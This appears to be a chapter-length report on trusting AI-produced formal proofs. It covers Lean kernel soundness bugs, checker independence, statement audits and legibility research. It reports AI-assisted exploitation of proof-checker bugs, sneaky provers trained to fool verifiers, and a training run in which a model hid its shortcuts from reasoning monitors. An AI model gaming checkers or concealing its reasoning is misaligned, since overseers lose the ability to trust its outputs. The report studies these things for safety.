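Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing step. Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it.

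On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, which showed that the problem was in Lean and unrelated to the conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported the bug and released a corrected version the same day.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, published on de Moura's website, explained what had gone wrong. Lean users can define a new kind of object by describing how to build it. For example, a family tree could be a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel has to check every part of such a definition. When a definition refers to itself inside another one, as family trees do inside a list, the kernel first builds a simpler version. In some cases this step dropped a part before the kernel had checked it, so an attacker could hide nonsense there.

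Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug that left a name unchecked in another kind of expression. The false proof exploited both bugs by putting nonsense that the old nanoda would accept in the part that Lean never checked. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its code for these definitions was a translation of the official code.

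Ordinary users couldn't have triggered the Lean bug by accident. The part of Lean that reads what people type would have caught the bad definition, so an attacker had to write a program that passed it straight to the kernel.

Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs surfaced so close together, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models good enough to find such bugs had only just become available. De Moura expected more cases, and Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes him saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

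Lean's developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. Lean (2026) lists twelve kernel changes in its August release and describes five as fixes for soundness problems. Two of those five bugs, including the Collatz one, could have fooled the official kernel even when it was checking an exported proof.

### How much does another checker help?

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand. The chance that both accept a particular false proof is 1/1,000 multiplied by the chance that the second checker fails on a proof that has already fooled the first. That second number is also 1/1,000 only if the checkers' mistakes are independent, in which case the chance that both fail is one in a million.

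Searching for a proof that fools both checkers makes that chance much larger. Even by blind trial and error, if each of a million independent attempts has a one-in-a-million chance, at least one fools both about 63 percent of the time. A better method is to find a bug in each checker and write a single proof that exploits both bugs, as the Collatz disproof did.

The risk from that kind of attacker depends on whether every checker has a bug the attacker can find, not on how rarely an honest proof would trigger one. If each checker had a 50 percent chance of containing such a bug, independently of the others, an attacker who could combine the bugs would beat two checkers 25 percent of the time, five about 3 percent and ten about 0.1 percent. Extra checkers are still worth having, but two would not bring the chance of being fooled anywhere near one in a million.

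An attacker cannot always combine the bugs, because each checker has to accept the whole proof, including the parts meant to fool the others. The Lean bug made combining them easier than usual, since the official kernel would ignore anything in the unchecked part.

Different checkers can also make the same mistake even when no one is trying to fool them. The Arena runs every entry on 97 invalid proofs. In late November, 27 of the 36 entries accepted none of them, and the other nine made 29 mistakes in total. Six of the 29 were on a single test, although the average was less than one mistake for every three tests. Judging by their names, some of those six programs are variants of one another, but the six include kernels written in Rust, C++, Fortran and Lean. Writing a kernel in another language protects against coding errors, but two programmers can still misunderstand the same difficult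 rule.

AI might make checkers less independent too. Paulo Matos designed a programming language for AI agents, called Vow, and had Claude Code write a whole Lean kernel in it. According to its page in Lean's Arena, the kernel rejected 84 of the invalid proofs, accepted two and declined to judge eleven. A model can now write both a proof and the program that checks it, and might get the same rule wrong in both. Even checkers written by different models could share a mistake if the models had learned from the same public kernels.

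### Should the kernel do less?

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic. He complained that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels, but said he wasn't gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Isabelle uses a design that Robin Milner's group developed in Edinburgh in the 1970s. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, the software has a protected data type for theorems. The only way to create a theorem is to apply one of the kernel's rules to axioms or existing theorems. The computer doesn't have to store the proof, since the theorem's existence shows that the rules were followed.

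A kernel of this kind can be tiny. A Hacker News commenter put the kernel of HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle, at about 500 lines in a single file. A message in the Agda mailing list thread *Small Kernel* (2019) estimated Rocq's at more than 10,000 lines.

Lean and Rocq need bigger kernels partly because these process recursive definitions directly and can run them as programs. HOL Light's users build such definitions out of simpler notions, outside the kernel. That takes more work, but if the code that builds them has a bug, the kernel should reject the result. The July bug was in the kind of code that HOL Light leaves out of its kernel, which supports Paulson's argument.

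Commenters on Hacker News replied that many users of Lean and Rocq want to write programs and prove things about them in the same language. Storing proofs also helps anyone who distrusts a kernel, because other people's kernels can check the proofs later. The Riemann proof could be run through nanoda only because Lean had kept it.

In principle, a system could have both a very simple kernel and stored proofs. One commenter wondered whether Lean could be rebuilt with more of its calculation outside the kernel. The proofs would probably be longer, because they would have to spell out every calculation that the kernel now does itself.

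### Checking the Riemann proof

The people who checked the Riemann proof in November used all four protections. According to a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, quoted by Mint (2026), they ran it through Lean's official kernel, two checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and checkers that other people had written in several languages. They checked an export of the proof, so that no code in Alpöge's files could interfere.

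Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. The table shows their status on 22 November, as reported in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile the code | All 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines) compiled without errors |
| Rebuild it on a machine with no network connection | The export was identical, byte for byte |
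| Run nanoda on the export | Accepted in 27 minutes and 42 seconds |
| Run con-leche on the export | Accepted |
| Run lean4lean on each file | Accepted all of them, five only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| Run the official kernel | Accepted each file; a second run, on the whole export, hadn't finished |
| Compare the theorems with the intended statements | Two separate tools matched all five |
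| List the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones |

Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports that the nanoda run used 80 processor threads, and that dozens of people produced the same 61,570,595,788-byte export on their own computers. The export was more than ten times the size of Mathlib's. Because their copies were identical, these people could be certain that they were all checking the same proof, which Wittgenstein thought essential to something's being a proof. Michael Rubinstein, who later wrote a guide to the argument, also ran nanoda. It accepted 1,484,729 declarations without an error, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*.

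These checks had to guard against a false proof even if nobody meant to cheat, because an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept could stumble on a soundness bug and use it. Alpöge didn't understand the proof well enough to be sure of noticing this. Sutherland nevertheless put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

Later work on the Riemann proof supports him without relying on the kernels. When Gopinathan cut down the Collatz disproof, only the trick remained. Shortening the Riemann proof still left 76,000 lines, and mathematicians have since traced a recognizable argument about prime numbers through the code. This is weaker evidence than a kernel accepting the proof, since nobody has read the whole argument and a trick could survive the shortening, but a bug shared by every kernel wouldn't explain why the argument makes sense.

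### Checkers with proofs of their own

According to the Lean communities' statement, con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof, which is a protection that testing can't provide.

A toy checker shows how a proof like that can work. Suppose the checker decides whether numbers are even, and has only two rules:

1. It accepts that 0 is even.
2. If it has accepted that *n* is even, it accepts that *n* + 2 is even.

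To prove the checker correct, you show that neither rule can derive a false statement from true ones. Zero is twice 0, so rule 1 is safe. If *n* is twice *k*, then *n* + 2 is twice (*k* + 1), so rule 2 is safe. This argument covers every derivation, however long or tricky, so no search can find one that makes the checker accept that 7 is even.

A correctness proof for a Lean checker has to cover many more rules and show that the program applies them properly. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly so that people could attempt such a proof in Lean itself. They can't do this directly with the official kernel, which is written in C++.

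The guarantee covers only what the checker accepts, so a program that rejected everything would also satisfy it. Con-leche declined to judge six of the Arena's 150 valid proofs and three of the 97 invalid ones, and judged all the others correctly.

A correctness proof also depends on assumptions, including that the logic itself is free of contradictions. Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent together with extra axioms, which say that there are infinite sets too large for the ordinary axioms to prove they exist. Mathematicians have studied such axioms for decades without finding a contradiction, but some assumption of this kind will always be needed because of Löb's theorem.

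Something also has to check the correctness proof. If Lean's kernel does, a bug in the kernel might let a faulty proof through. This is less likely to cause harm because the checker would need a real flaw and the kernel would have to accept its correctness proof despite that flaw. In the Arena, 27 of the 36 entries accept a large test file named after con-leche, so con-leche's code has at least passed many kernels besides Lean's own.

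A correctness proof also doesn't remove the need to trust the compiler and the processor. In a discussion of how to check proofs from AI systems that might cheat, Jason Rute pointed out that even a formally verified checker is only as trustworthy as all the software beneath it (Rute, 2025). In April 2026, a Hacker News discussion concerned a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program, including con-leche. Con-ron is written in Rust, so it is a useful second check, and running both checkers on different machines makes a chance hardware error unlikely to matter.

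### What people have to understand instead

People can rely on a checker without understanding the proof, as long as somebody understands the checker. That means understanding 500 lines of code and a simple logic for HOL Light, or a longer program, a more complicated logic and three axioms for Lean. Either takes far less work than reading 17 million lines, and nobody has to repeat it for the next proof. Bugs that attackers find also make this work easier over time, because the Arena's organizers can turn them into tests for every other kernel.

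Few people do this work, though. Most mathematicians who accept the Riemann proof have never read a kernel and rely on specialists such as Carneiro, Bailey and Breitner. They have better reason to trust these specialists than to trust experts who vouch for a single long proof, because strangers use powerful AI models to attack kernels, and anyone who finds a flaw can demonstrate it in a few lines.

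The checkers that are easiest to read aren't always the most useful. Breitner's own entry, a deliberately naive kernel in Lean, declines 45 of the 150 valid tests and can't check Mathlib. The fastest entry checks Mathlib with about 1/32 of the computation that the official kernel needs, but faster checkers usually need cleverer code, in which bugs are harder to find. A correctness proof makes this less of a problem, because people can then read the theorem about what the program accepts instead of reading the program's code.

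They would still have to read the statement the proof is supposed to establish. Even if Con-leche worked perfectly, it could still accept the theorem from the beginning of this report in which somebody had renamed `IsEven` to `IsPrime`.

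## Audits of whether the formal statement says what was meant

Anyone who looks up the definition of `IsPrime` in that theorem will see that it describes even numbers. The definitions behind a research result are much harder to check, because the reader has to know both the mathematics and the proof assistant's language.

### Fetzer's argument and the regress

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer joined the debate that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had started about proving that software works. As Kallel and El Louadi (2026) summarize his argument in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, a formal proof relates formal objects to one another. It can't show that a formal object matches something outside the formal system, because that match isn't a formal relation. Fetzer had physical machines in mind. For example, a programmer can prove that a pocket calculator's program adds correctly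 if the chip follows its published instructions, but the proof can't show that a particular chip does, because the chip might be faulty.

Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematics, where the thing outside the formal system is the question mathematicians have in mind. They derive a regress:

1. Suppose you want a program to check that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q.
2. The program can only compare formal texts, so somebody has to give it a formal version of Q, called S′.
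3. Somebody then has to check that S′ matches Q, which is the problem you started with.

The regress stops only when a person reads one of the formal versions and judges that it matches what they meant. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no tool could ever make this judgment in the person's place.

Step 2 is true of programs that compare formal texts, but a language model can read the question in English and the statement in Lean and give an opinion on whether they match. Its opinion isn't a proof, so people need to know how often it is wrong. Researchers score automatic translation into formal languages against pairs of statements that people have already matched. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, a good score therefore depends on human judgement and doesn't guarantee a correct translation of a question that nobody has paired yet. Machines may well become good at this task, but people will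 have to judge some statements themselves before they can trust the machines.

### What machines can check

Lean can help check a definition of even numbers by proving that it picks out the same numbers as a second definition, such as that a number is even if dividing it by 2 leaves no remainder. If two people wrote the definitions separately, the proof is good evidence that neither made a slip. But they could still share an assumption. In Lean, `Nat` means the whole numbers from 0 upwards, so two definitions that use it would both leave out −4. Only someone who knows what the question was about can judge whether that matters.

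Programs can also test a definition on known cases. A definition of "prime" should accept 5 and reject 4, but the mislabelled `IsPrime` does the opposite. People have to supply the right answers, but judging whether 5 is prime is much easier than judging a page of definitions.

Hales and colleagues proved a theorem for the formal Kepler proof that collects facts a reader would expect from the definitions behind the main statement. For instance, any number to the power 0 is 1, and a set with one element has size 1. To show that the library's π is the usual one, they proved that π/4 differs from any partial sum of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … by no more than the next term.

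Another check is to derive an equivalent statement that is easier for people to read. Head Topics reports that Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks on the Riemann proof, also tested whether it could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Jeffrey Lagarias found one that needs no complex numbers. Let *H* be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive whole number *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to at most *H* + *e*^*H* ln *H*. For *n* = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the limit is about 12.8. If someone derived this inequality in Lean, people could check its meaning without reading Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

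The regress still ends with a human judgement, but people can choose which version of the statement to judge and can replace one hard judgement with many easy ones. Kallel and El Louadi argue that better automation leaves less independent evidence to support the final judgement. These checks suggest that automation can also supply such evidence.

### One constant or many

The formal Kepler proof shows how a small change in wording can alter a theorem. Kepler's 74 percent limit is about how densely balls can be packed, but the formal version mentions neither balls nor density. It represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set *V* of their centres, which have to be at least 2 apart, and says:

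**For every packing *V* there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a sphere of radius *r* around the origin contains at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*² points of *V*.**

The sphere has the volume of *r*³ balls, and π/√18 is about 0.74, so the first term is the 74 percent limit. The second term allows for irregularities near the sphere's surface. Dividing by *r*³ turns the limit into a density of 0.74 + *c*/*r*. A stronger version would begin differently:

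**There is a number *c* such that, for every packing *V* and every *r* ≥ 1, …**

"Every lock has a key that opens it" differs from "one key opens every lock" in the same way.

Suppose someone claims to have packed 1,000 balls with all their centres inside a sphere of radius 5. This is impossible, because the balls would have to fit inside a sphere of radius 6, which has the volume of only 216 balls. But the inequality in the weaker version doesn't rule it out, because *c* may depend on the packing. If you choose *c* = 1,000, the limit is above 1,000 for every *r*. The same choice works for any 1,000 balls, so the weaker version places no limit on finite packings. If a single *c* had to work for every packing, and it was 10, the limit at *r* = 5 would be about 93 + 250 = 343, which would rule out the claim.

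The weaker version is enough for Kepler's conjecture itself. The conjecture concerns the density of an infinite packing as the container grows, and *c* stays fixed for any one packing. If *c* is 50, the error *c*/*r* is 0.5 at a radius of 100 and 0.0005 at a radius of 100,000, so the density can't end up above 74 percent.

Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, wanted limits on the density of finite packings, so worked through the proof to calculate a single constant that holds for all of them. Hales gives its value as 24,373 and notes that a smaller one may exist. With that constant, the limit of 0.74 + *c*/*r* is too high to be useful until the radius passes about 94,000, because it is more than 1 for any smaller radius.

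Kallel and El Louadi call the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture the clearest documented case of a misplaced quantifier, and write that the intended statement requires a single constant for all packings. The original paper doesn't support this. Hales and colleagues say there that one constant does work for all packings, but that they deliberately formalized only a weaker statement, which gives the traditional conjecture in the limit. Someone who wanted to know how many spheres fit in a container could still misread a theorem named `the_kepler_conjecture`, so whether a statement is faithful depends partly on what its reader wants to use it for.

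### Ten proofs and 218 definitions

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a complete Lean proof that used only the three standard axioms. It put the statements in twelve separate files so that people could read them without the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements at 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements, which people had to read, would fill perhaps twenty or thirty printed pages.

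Those pages are dense, though, with 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written specially for the twelve files. Two of the results needed only three definitions each, but one about arranging points on spheres needed 60, and one about the closest vector problem needed 40. The closest vector problem is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target, and some quantum-resistant cryptography depends on this being hard when the grid has many dimensions. To state that the problem is hard, the file defines its own model of a computer, way of checking answers and version of the complexity class NP. If any of these differs from the usual notion, the theorem may not mean what cryptographers think it means.

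Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, because many people have already examined them. Their count doesn't separate definitions Mathlib could have supplied from those it lacked, so we can't tell from it how many of the 218 were avoidable. They acknowledge that file size is a crude measure of reading effort and that some definitions are much harder to check than others.

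OpenAI's records listed the whole collection as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert had checked the statements, though they concede that someone may have read them without recording it.

### The Connes dispute

One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the ways of rearranging a deck of cards. Mathematicians can build an object called a group von Neumann algebra from a group, and different groups can produce the same algebra. The conjecture, as described in MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, is that this never happens for countable groups that have both infinite conjugacy classes (ICC) and a kind of rigidity called Kazhdan's property (T).

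To get a conjugate of an operation, you undo some other operation, do the original one, and then redo the other. In an ICC group, every operation except "do nothing" has infinitely many conjugates. One example is the group of operations that each move finitely many cards in an endless row. The conjugates of "swap the first two cards" include swapping any other two, so there are infinitely many. But when the operations are adding whole numbers, "add 3" has no conjugate but itself. For example, if you subtract 5, add 3 and then add 5, you have just added 3.

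Within a day of OpenAI's release, somebody posted a critique claiming that the groups in the counterexample weren't ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's own group theory. They also noticed that the critique seemed to be machine-generated and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. AI systems from other laboratories also produced counterexamples, and some people decided who was right by asking language models.

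According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the proof checkers had already ruled out the objection, because they would have rejected any proof that didn't show that the groups met the condition. Kallel and El Louadi describe the dispute as being about whether certain lemmas apply to these groups, but a kernel checks that. To sustain the objection, a critic would have to find a bug in the checkers or a definition in the file that means something unusual.

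The definition of property (T) does need an expert's attention. Property (T) is a condition on how a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group, while mathematicians working on paper would consider all of them. For a countable group this should make no difference, because a group that fails the condition on some huge Hilbert space also fails it on a part small enough to fit in the lowest universe. But a reader has to know Lean to notice the restriction and know the subject well to see why it should be harmless.

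By late August, Kallel and El Louadi could find no public record of a qualified specialist who had read the 223-line statement and said what it meant. MathWorld now describes the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI's construction. This shows that its editors accept the result, but their acceptance is weaker evidence about the statement than a specialist's signed audit would be.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's unit distance result from May, which five mathematicians explained in a paper on the day it came out. They think the outcomes differed because of those mathematicians. But the unit distance problem is also far easier to state, and we can't tell from two cases which difference mattered more.

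### A definition that was there first

Mathlib already had a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had checked, so Alpöge didn't have to write one. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the Lean and Mathlib communities' account of how they compared that version with his theorem. They put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and the comparison tools matched his theorem to that file. The separate file mattered because a library of 17 million lines has many places where a familiar name could be defined to mean something else, as with `IsPrime`.

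Even a one-line formal statement can differ from what was meant. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so dividing by zero gives zero. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib has to give it one. A careless version of the Riemann hypothesis could therefore depend on that arbitrary value, which has nothing to do with prime numbers. Mathlib's version avoids this by excluding the input 1.

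The statements of Alpöge's five theorems depend on 51,692 declarations, compared with 218 new definitions in the August files. But mathematicians had used the library's definitions in many other theorems, and a serious mistake in them would probably have made some of those theorems impossible to prove. Few questions have definitions that have been tested this way. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than 160 years, but an AI system may settle questions that nobody had thought worth adding to a library.

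### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

People can also disagree about whether a written question is the one they cared about, even when the formal statement matches it exactly. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for an answer. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which lists four statements. Proving any one of them is enough to be eligible for the prize, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026).

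| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | All of space | A smooth force is allowed | The flow can break down |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | A smooth force is allowed | The flow can break down |

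C is not the opposite of A, because both could be true. A fluid that can break down when something pushes it might still stay smooth forever when nothing does.

OpenAI's September proof established C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a smooth force sets the fluid moving from rest. The force stays smooth even as the fluid's speed grows without limit, so the proof doesn't rely on an infinitely strong force. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". But Scientific American described forcing as "the often-ignored piece of the Clay problem", and *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real one.

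On 20 November, the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that the flow can break down without a force. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they relied heavily on AI and that the proof came with a Lean version. Understanding AI called this result stronger than OpenAI's. A force of zero counts as smooth, so a breakdown without a force is also an example of what C and D allow, but OpenAI's result doesn't settle whether the flow can break down without a force.

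Credit in a related problem also depended on whether the equations included a force. The Euler equations describe a fluid with no viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. OpenAI acknowledged that Alpöge and Buckmaster were the first to show that these equations can break down with a force, while its own agents had proved that the equations can break down without one.

The disagreement about Navier–Stokes is over which part of Fefferman's problem description mattered, and it doesn't depend on any mistake in the Lean code. Experts differed even though his description was careful and had been public for 26 years. So when the regress ends with a person's judgement, another qualified person may judge differently. OpenAI had given different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and the agents proved the version with a force. Anyone who sets a question for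 a powerful solver should expect an answer to the easiest version that the wording allows. The same is true for people who write safety specifications for AI systems.

### A short text with few readers

Kallel and El Louadi think that a specialist in von Neumann algebras who reads Lean fluently could read the 223 lines of the Connes statement in an afternoon, though settling the dispute might take days. Very few people have both skills. Most mathematicians would need months of study to follow each line, so the statement's legibility depends much more on the reader than on its length.

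According to Hales and colleagues, only a small part of auditing a formal proof requires specialized mathematics, and any trained user of the proof assistant can do the rest. But specialists' time limits how fast people can audit new results. Suppose a field has twenty suitable specialists who can each spare five hours a month, and each audit takes twenty hours of specialist time. They can audit five statements a month, even if AI systems produce five hundred.

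Readers who worked through a whole proof also checked its statement along the way. A reader of the mislabelled theorem would soon wonder why a proof about primes involved repeatedly doubling numbers. An auditor who reads only the statement doesn't get that warning. The auditor also doesn't learn a new technique, and so has less reason to volunteer.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest treating this audit as a separate job, done by a named person who gets credit and, where possible, pay. They also suggest that authors list the definitions they wrote themselves and label each result by how much scrutiny its statement has had. The lowest label would mean only that a kernel had accepted the proof, and the highest would mean that an expert had audited the statement and argued in print that it matched the question.

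They assume that nothing will make an expert audit take much less work, which seems too pessimistic. If someone adds a careful definition of property (T) to Mathlib, auditors of later theorems can rely on it instead of starting again, and people who use it in proofs will probably notice if it has unexpected consequences. But experts would have to review that definition first, and Mathlib's review queue is already long.

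## Experiments that change the system or change the reader

How well someone can follow a formal text such as the Connes statement depends heavily on what they already know, but careless writing can make even a simple argument hard for anyone to follow. To separate these effects, researchers can change how an AI system writes and keep the same kind of reader, or keep the system unchanged and teach the readers. Most of these experiments use school arithmetic, exam questions or board games, because researchers have to know the right answers to tell whether a reader has understood.

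### Training a model to convince a weaker one

A model trained only to get answers right may stop writing solutions that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, began to include several methods for the same problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

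The researchers, who were at OpenAI, then set up a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover gets other problems and, for each one, an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. When helpful, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When sneaky, it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
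3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start again with a fresh copy of each model.

One sneaky solution was for a problem about two people splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. Since 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875, they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. The sneaky solution gave the quotient as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and concluded that they should pay $100 each. Its other steps were reasonable. As the verifier learns to catch errors like this, the prover needs subtler ones when it is sneaky, and when it is helpful it has an incentive to write so that a mistake would stand out.

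Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people found the solutions clearer. They showed 75 people a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, again for 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately after later rounds of training. By the end, they did as well as they had on solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the trained prover solved many more problems than that model. Neither the prover nor the small model that checked its solutions had learned from these people's judgements, so whatever made the solutions easier for the small model to check also helped people check them.

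The prover became more legible but less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the prover's accuracy as 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model that was free to write unintelligibly.

This experiment tested whether people could verify the solutions, which is easier than understanding them. A judge can notice a wrong division without learning how to solve the next problem. There is also little evidence on how well people resist the sneaky solutions. In a pilot study, participants got worse at spotting the errors as the rounds went on, but there were only ten of them. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

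The size of the verifier mattered too. A verifier a thousandth the size of the prover worked well, but with one a tenth that size, the prover's solutions turned into nonsense, and with one as large as the prover, they were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped. Anyone who trains a system to be legible therefore has to choose a reader to train it for, and that choice affects how the system writes for everyone else.

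### One model to solve and another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy might be avoidable if one model solved the problem in its own way and a second model rewrote the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver answered 57.0 percent of the test problems correctly. After a translator rewrote each solution so that a verifier could check it, 56.9 percent of the answers were correct. When they trained a single model by a method similar to the one from 2024, it reached only 22.3 percent. They add that this model may also have done badly because it couldn't reason privately before writing its proof.

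The translations became shorter and better structured during training, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They also count a translation as "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, even if it gets there by a completely different route. This needn't matter for a theorem, since a proof is valid however anyone found it, but it does matter if people are reading a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing and why.

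An accident at Google shows the risk of training that kind of reasoning directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Designers who follow the supervisability principle, and so concentrate on outward behaviour, would have to compare what a model writes with what it does.

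### Does a shorter formal proof help?

A model can't hide a faulty step in a formal proof this way, because Lean's kernel checks the proof itself. Researchers can therefore let a model rewrite a proof freely and keep any version that passes. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite proofs because AI provers were writing ones that were correct but "inscrutable". One prover's Lean solution to a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the same argument in ordinary language.

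ProofOptimizer first deletes commands that do nothing from a proof. It then writes many shorter versions, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts, and repeats this on that version. Gu and colleagues measured length in tokens, such as names and symbols. On 194 competition problems, the average proof length fell from 334 tokens to 75. On 75 harder problems from the Putnam, a university competition, the average fell from 1,468 to 811. One of the Putnam proofs shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76.

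Many of the shorter proofs also ran faster in Lean and were slightly better for training other models. But a short proof isn't always clear to people. In the proof about even numbers, for example, `omega` is shorter than the `rw` instruction but hides the rule about brackets. Gu and colleagues themselves list unnecessary use of powerful automatic commands among the faults of AI-written proofs, yet rewarding brevity encourages a model to use such a command whenever it can replace several simple ones. People who rewrite proofs for readers often make them longer, as Sernau's team did in their readable version of the Riemann proof.

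The method would work with any measure of simplicity that a computer can calculate. The difficulty is finding one that tracks what readers learn.

### Three kinds of reader, one model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, is a useful example because three research groups have tested its reasoning on different readers.

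*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. R1 scored 99.2 percent, and four other models scored between 97.3 and 99.9 percent. The rating depends on who asked the question. R1 sometimes switches to Chinese, which lowers its score if the user wrote in English, even though someone who reads Chinese might follow the reasoning.

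Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about questions such as which events overlapped in time. Each person saw one of four kinds of reasoning. R1's own reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well people felt they had understood it, while summaries of it scored 4.55. Yet when the researchers trained four small models on each kind, three of the models learned most from R1's original reasoning. The ratings measure only how clear the reasoning seemed, because nobody tested what the participants had understood.

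Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text, but reasoning can be meaningful throughout and still skip steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. They gave small models increasingly long beginnings of a larger model's reasoning and checked whether the small models could finish the problem. They then ranked twelve large models by how often the small models succeeded using their reasoning.

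R1 came third. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve, came eleventh, although Gemini had given it 99.7 percent for legibility. A strong reader may not notice a missing step that stops a weak reader, because it can easily fill the gap. Longer reasoning also tended to help the small models more, which is another reason not to assume that shorter reasoning is clearer.

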